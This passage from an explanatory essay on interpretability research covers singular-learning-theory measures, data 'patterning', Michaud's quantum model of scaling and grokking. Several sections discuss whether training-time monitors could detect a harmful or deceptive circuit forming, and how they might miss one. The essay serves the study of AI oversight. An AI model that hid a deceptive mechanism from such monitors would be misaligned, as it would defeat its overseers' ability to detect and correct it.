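An independent group at the University of California, Los Angeles, has since raised doubts about what such measurements mean in larger models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B learns to close nested brackets, using 154 checkpoints from its training. They first identified a circuit by intervening on the model, without looking at the geometry. The circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 components (its attention heads and the other processing blocks in its layers). Then they measured how steeply the loss rose around each component's weights and compared this with how much removing the component changed the model's predictions.

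Between checkpoints, changes in the two measures had a median correlation of 0.51. But when the researchers compared each component's steepness with the typical effect of removing any component, the correlation was 0.50. Much of the agreement therefore came from a trend across the whole model. A count of how many directions the data constrain, which is closer to the learning coefficient, was more specific to each component, but it hardly followed the circuit's growth, with a correlation of 0.09. The circuit's components were getting stronger along directions that were already constrained, which doesn't change the count. This is a serious problem for an alarm, because a dangerous circuit could grow in the same way.

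Ji and colleagues also found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Tethering the sampler strongly enough to prevent this produced an estimate that reflected only the prior. So a coefficient estimated in a large model may not describe the neighbourhood of the trained solution at all. Oddly, the standard sampler's estimate correlated at 0.46 with the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last unclosed bracket was, which the strictly local measures missed.

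The bracket skill improved gradually, and the finished model closed only 59.5% of brackets correctly. This is one synthetic task in one model, so it can't show how often models gain skills suddenly. But it is the first of the failures that Hoogland and his co-authors had listed, because a monitor looking for a sharp transition would have had little to detect.

### From watching to steering

Timaeus's more recent work tries to control what forms. It relies on susceptibilities, a term from physics for how strongly a system responds to a small push. Here the push is a slight increase in the weight of one training example, and the response is a change in some measured property of the model. Researchers can estimate this without retraining. They sample many weight settings near the trained one and check whether the settings that do better on that example also have more of the property. If *φ*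 is the property, *ℓ* the loss on the example and *L* the average loss, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(*φ*, *ℓ* − *L*)

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) run this calculation backwards, choosing the change they want inside the model and working out which examples to emphasise. In one experiment they used susceptibilities to pick out the tokens most closely tied to induction heads in the 3-million-parameter model, then retrained it with those tokens weighted at zero, one, two or four times the usual amount. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With higher weights they formed sooner, and models at the highest weight often had three instead of the usual one or two. The result shows that susceptibilities find the right tokens, but it only modestly supports the rest of the theory, because anyone might guess that a model which never has to predict repeated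 phrases won't learn to continue them.

Their second experiment is much closer to the problem of deception. They trained models to judge whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested, but left out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore get a perfect score either by checking the nesting or by just counting the parentheses, and only the missing strings could be used to tell which rule it had learned. In theory, when two solutions have equal loss, the model should learn the one with the lower learning coefficient. So Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's.

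They trained 100 models on each set of data. With the original data, average accuracy on the missing strings was 31%. When they added strings that were almost correctly nested, which raised the coefficient of the nesting rule, all 100 models learned to count and accuracy fell to 0.4%. Adding other strings, meant to make counting harder, raised accuracy to 49.7%. Both rules gave the right answer on every added string, so the added data changed how the models generalised without including any case on which the rules disagree. The second set of strings changed accuracy in the direction Wang and Murfet had predicted, but not for the reason they had predicted, because it lowered the coefficients of both rules, and the nesting rule's by more. They still describe the link between Bayesian preference and gradient descent as a hypothesis.

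In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a practical problem. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and many reward models favour long, heavily formatted answers. Wang and colleagues reweighted the training data of a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on comparisons where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer did. This is roughly what removing a bias should look like, since the model had been getting the easy comparisons right partly because it favoured elaborate answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the model did not become better at judging answers in general. The reweighting also hurt performance on a group of safety questions that a model ought to answer. Wang and colleagues traced this to a small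 class of training examples and confirmed the cause by removing them.

### Could it catch a harmful trait?

None of this work has caught a harmful trait forming in a large model. The reward model experiment comes closest, but the bias was well known, a benchmark built to expose it was available, and the researchers diagnosed it in a finished model and then trained again. The patterning experiments haven't tested the magnet idea either. A small push at a critical moment might do more than the same push at any other time, but Wang and Murfet chose their changes to the data before training began and left adjusting them during training to future work.

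Hoogland told the physicist Stephen Hsu in February 2026 that "we just really do not understand how these systems work", and that this was also true of the people building them. Later that year he and his colleagues joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute in a new organisation, Resolution. Its founders expect singular learning theory to supply only part of an answer. In the launch post, Resolution suggested that the theory might provide "the knobs" (when to intervene in training) but not their settings (what the model's behaviour should be).

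A convincing demonstration would start with several large training runs, some of them on data known to produce a hidden harmful behaviour. The people monitoring the runs wouldn't know which were which. They would have to flag the harmful runs before ordinary tests of behaviour did, without also flagging many of the harmless ones, and do better than a probe that takes little compute and is run on every checkpoint. To test Hoogland's worry about crystallised capabilities, the researchers would then apply the same correction to copies of a harmful run, correcting some when the run was flagged and others at the end of training. If the late correction worked just as well, there would be much less reason to monitor the whole of training.

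## Eric Michaud on skills learned one at a time

Hoogland's plan works best if networks change suddenly as they learn. Michaud told Trazzi that language models might make a very large number of small, abrupt gains that are hidden in their average loss, which falls smoothly both during training and as models get larger.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues had set out the idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), four months before the interview. They suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a network either has or lacks. They call these quanta, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, so a well-trained network learns those first, and a larger network gets further down the list. Basic grammar comes early, and Michaud's example of a late quantum was knowing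 where his supervisor, the physicist Max Tegmark, works.

If this is right, interpretability researchers could list the quanta, find the circuit behind each one and understand the network as a collection of these parts. Michaud suggested in *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability* that a large enough model might contain a mechanism for reasoning about deception. Researchers could then identify it and notice whenever the model used it.

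### From a list of skills to a scaling law

Loss usually falls as a power of a model's size, which makes a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. To get this from the list, suppose that a network needs the *k*-th quantum for a fraction of its predictions

*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^(−(*a*+1))

Suppose also that each prediction needs at most one quantum, and that having the right one always lowers the loss by the same amount. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta still pays for all the later ones. Their frequencies add up to roughly

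∫ₙ^∞ *k*^(−(*a*+1)) d*k* = *n*^(−*a*) / *a*

so the avoidable part of the loss falls as *n*^(−*a*).

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the number of parameters *N*, and the avoidable loss falls as *N*^(−*a*). Limited data give a different exponent. Suppose a network has to see some fixed number of relevant examples to learn a quantum. A training set of *D* examples contains about *Dp*ₖ that involve the *k*-th quantum, so the network learns the quanta up to the *n*-th, where *Dp*ₙ equals that fixed number. Then *n* is proportional to *D*^(1/(*a*+1)), and the loss falls as *D*^(−*a*/(*a*+1)).

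For *a* = 0.5, the exponents are 1/2 for parameters and 1/3 for data. Using 100 times as many parameters would cut the avoidable loss by a factor of 10, but using 100 times as much data would cut it by a factor of only about 4.6. Data help less because each new quantum is rarer than the one before, so learning it takes more text but no more parameters.

Michaud and colleagues first tried this on artificial data built to make the story true. Each input was a string of zeros and ones. One part of the string selected one of 500 subtasks, each of which was to say whether the sum of three particular digits in the other part was odd or even. The frequency of the *k*-th subtask was proportional to *k*^(−1.4), so the hundredth was about 630 times rarer than the first. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss over all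 the subtasks fell smoothly.

Many abrupt gains can therefore produce a smooth curve. Even here, though, the measured exponent for training time was 0.45 rather than the 0.29 predicted by the theory, because the network learned many of the rarer subtasks sooner than expected.

### The evidence from language models

For real text, Michaud and his colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models, all but the largest, on about 10 million tokens. The paper's parameter counts exclude the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, so the smallest model is listed at 19 million parameters rather than 70 million. Across the six smallest models, average loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so halving it would take about 4,200 times as many parameters. They left the seventh out of the fit because it didn't follow the trend.

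Average loss can't show whether individual gains are abrupt, so they looked at single tokens. On some tokens, the loss stays high and then drops to nearly zero at one model size. Michaud told Trazzi that these tokens seemed more likely to involve facts. Most tokens, though, improve at several sizes. He attributes this to most predictions drawing on several quanta, as a person's height depends on many genes.

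This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps will fit any smooth curve. The sharp curves are also weaker evidence than they look. The team had only one training run at each size, so a sudden drop could be noise, as they acknowledged. Among 10 million tokens, some will also have curves that look sharp by chance.

They then tried to find the quanta. They computed a separate gradient for each token, since predictions that rely on the same circuit should require similar changes to the weights. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly with at least 90% confidence, and grouped them by gradient into 400 clusters. One cluster contained line breaks in documents with lines of limited length, which the model can predict only by tracking the length of earlier lines. Another contained tokens that continued numerical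 sequences. Others were simpler, such as commas after "however". Michaud said that many of the clusters were interesting and some were junk.

He also told Trazzi that the method forces the results to be discrete, since it puts every token in exactly one cluster. Michaud's main example of a discrete skill was induction, the copying of repeated phrases, which appears in language models rather suddenly. But according to the paper, the team removed tokens that the model could have predicted by induction, partly because they were so common and partly because the method had trouble grouping them. If the method has trouble with the clearest known case of a quantum, it may well miss others.

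The theory also predicts how quickly the clusters shrink with rank. Michaud gave Trazzi rough figures of 50 tokens in the hundredth-largest cluster and 20 in the two-hundredth, which imply a slope of about −1.3 on logarithmic scales. The paper reports −1.24, while the loss curve implies −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they considered the paper's two slopes to be in rough agreement.

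Michaud was right to call the result "very tentative", because the agreement is weaker than it sounds. The slope is −(*a* + 1), so the clusters imply that *a* is 0.24, nearly three times the 0.083 from the loss curve. With *a* = 0.24, halving the loss would take only about 18 times as many parameters, instead of 4,200. When the team tried the method on their artificial data, which had a known slope of −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

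The value of *a* also affects how useful a list of quanta would be for safety. If *a* is 0.24, a list of the million most common quanta would cover about 97% of the predictions that need one. If it is 0.083, the list would cover only about 70%, and the rest would depend on skills too rare to be on it. A mechanism for deception could easily be among those rare skills, since a model might seldom need it to predict ordinary text. Nanda's later worry about unexplained remainders therefore applies here even if Michaud's theory is correct.

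Michaud's paper concludes that published scaling results are also too messy to support or contradict his theory. The theory predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, while some rival theories predict that the two are equal. He told Trazzi that when he plotted the exponents from earlier studies, the points were "all over the figure". OpenAI's original study found the opposite of his prediction, with loss falling faster with data than with parameters. The result from DeepMind's Chinchilla study fell between the line his theory predicts and the rival one, slightly closer to his.

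### Grokking

Grokking is a dramatic case of a network seeming to learn something all at once. Researchers at OpenAI discovered it when they trained small networks on some of the possible examples of tasks such as modular addition. The networks soon got every training example right but nearly all the others wrong. After much more training on the same data, they began to get the unseen examples right too.

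In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this process inside the network that adds modulo 113 by combining waves. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Because they knew which five waves the finished network used, they could check how much it already relied on them at earlier stages of training.

Their most telling measure was excluded loss. They deleted those five waves from the network's output and measured the loss on the training examples. This does little harm to a network that has merely memorised the answers, because memorised answers don't depend on any particular few waves. It badly damages one that adds by rotation. The measure divided training into three phases, timed here in epochs, or passes through the training examples:

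| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays high | Rises steadily |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs the network's performance hardly changed on either the training examples or the unseen sums, while the network gradually moved from memorising to the rotation method. Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking the weights, seems to have driven the change, since the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does. The network still got the unseen sums wrong during this phase because its memorised part was interfering. Once the new circuit worked well enough, weight decay removed the memorised part, and the loss fell sharply. On The Inside View, Nanda called grokking "an illusion", because the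 generalisation was gradual and only the removal of the memorised part was sudden.

Michaud had partly allowed for this. He told Trazzi that training moves smoothly through the possible weights, and that for any algorithm someone could define a measure of how close the network is to it. He used "discrete" to mean that, judged by the loss, a skill is half-present for only a short time. Nanda's network fits that description, but its circuit was half-built for most of the 14,000 epochs. We can therefore infer very little from an abrupt gain in performance about how long the circuit behind it took to form.

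That is encouraging for anyone who wants advance warning, since the circuit was detectable thousands of epochs before the behaviour changed. But Nanda and his colleagues needed the finished network to know which waves to delete, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers still typically work out such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

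Michaud had found part of the same structure in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), for which he and his colleagues examined the vectors that such networks use to represent their inputs. As a network learned to generalise, its vectors for the numbers formed a ring, running from 0 up to the largest and back to 0. The researchers could see the ring but didn't know how the network used it. Nanda's work showed that placing the numbers on a circle is the first step in adding them by rotation. Nanda also pointed to a video of Michaud's in which the vectors, viewed along the axes of the final ring, already looked roughly circular near the start of training.

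### How special is grokking?

Grokking on modular addition would matter more if ordinary networks did the same thing. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in a network that recognises handwritten digits, but only by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and making the network's initial weights much larger than normal. The network then fitted its training images quickly and improved on new ones only much later.

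Their explanation depends on the overall size of the weights. Networks with very large weights can fit the training data in many ways, most of which generalise badly, and the ones that generalise well tend to have weights of a moderate size. A network that starts with large weights therefore finds a bad solution nearby and then has to wait for weight decay to shrink it. If the weights start at size *w*₀ and have to reach *w*꜀, and weight decay has strength *γ*, the wait is roughly

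*t* ≈ ln(*w*₀/*w*꜀) / *γ*

Halving the weight decay doubles the delay, and without weight decay or similar pressure the network may never generalise. The delay varied with weight decay in this way in a small artificial task.

The same method had a less dramatic effect on film reviews and molecules. With a thousand reviews and initial weights six times the normal size, the network fitted its training data by about step 100 and began to generalise around step 1,000, without a very sharp jump. With normal initial weights, the delay disappeared. Liu and colleagues also nearly eliminated grokking on arithmetic by holding the weights at a small size.

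The "omni" in the title is a little misleading. The experiments show that researchers can produce grokking on many kinds of data, but only under unusual training conditions. In this explanation, the delay is the time the weights take to shrink, which has no obvious connection to whether a skill is learned as a single unit.

Nanda came to a similar view of his own result. Looking back, he was proud to have reverse-engineered a real algorithm but thought people overrated grokking as a clue to how language models learn. He called it a fragile state that appears only when the settings are just right. With somewhat less data the network only memorises, and with somewhat more it generalises straight away. *Towards Understanding Grokking* supports this with experiments on the digits task, where grokking occurred at training settings between those that led the network to generalise promptly and those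 that led it only to memorise.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena* (2025) argues more broadly that many of the field's favourite puzzles don't represent the problems people meet when they use deep learning, so explaining them isn't always worth the effort. This is a fair warning against generalising from grokking to GPT-4. But Nanda's experiment showed that a network can change greatly inside while its loss curve stays flat, and that finding doesn't depend on grokking being common.

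### Steps or a slope?

The main alternative to Michaud's theory treats a network as approximating a smooth function over data that lie on a surface with *d* dimensions. A larger network can divide the surface into smaller patches and fit the function more closely on each one. With *N* patches, the width of each is proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*), so if the error shrinks as some power of that width, it also shrinks as a power of *N*. This power law doesn't require separate skills, and its exponent depends on the dimension of the data rather than on how often each skill is useful.

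Michaud told Trazzi he wasn't sure which view was right for language and wanted to offer a counterpoint to the idea that everything is smooth. When he and his colleagues revised the paper after the interview, they wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete underneath. They added that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than a huge number of hidden steps. They also doubted that quanta are independent, since some skills probably build on others.

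Both views could be partly right. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a mathematical model that gives Michaud's scaling law under some conditions and the smooth approximation law under others. Even where separate quanta exist, the model suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. That fits what researchers have seen inside networks better than learning in strict steps does. The rotation circuit and the bracket-closing skill that Ji and colleagues followed in Pythia-1B both formed gradually, although induction heads appear in a much shorter window.

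The gradual version would keep much of what made Michaud's idea attractive for interpretability. Researchers could still list the parts of a network even if those parts formed slowly. But they could no longer pick out a single moment when each part appears, and they would find it harder to say whether a half-formed part counts as present.

A better test would plant invented facts in the training text of large language models, some much more often than others, and train many copies of each model from different random starting weights. The model sizes would have to be close together. Comparing individual copies at each size would be more informative than checking whether their average loss falls smoothly, the test Michaud and colleagues suggested, because the average could look smooth just because different copies learn a fact at slightly different sizes. If learning is discrete, near the size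 where models start to learn a fact, some copies will know it and others won't, with few in between. If learning is gradual, most copies will know it partially.

The planted facts would also test the order of learning. Given the exponent from the Pythia loss curve, a model with ten times the parameters should be able to learn facts that are roughly twelve times as rare. A clear failure of that prediction would be evidence against the theory, which another smooth loss curve couldn't provide.

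Facts are the easy case, but deceiving someone requires a lot of other knowledge, including what they believe and are likely to check. So the researchers would need to repeat the test with skills that build on one another, disabling the parts of the network that seem to carry out one skill to see whether the others survive. If the damage always spread to the others, there might be no separate deception mechanism to put on Michaud's list.
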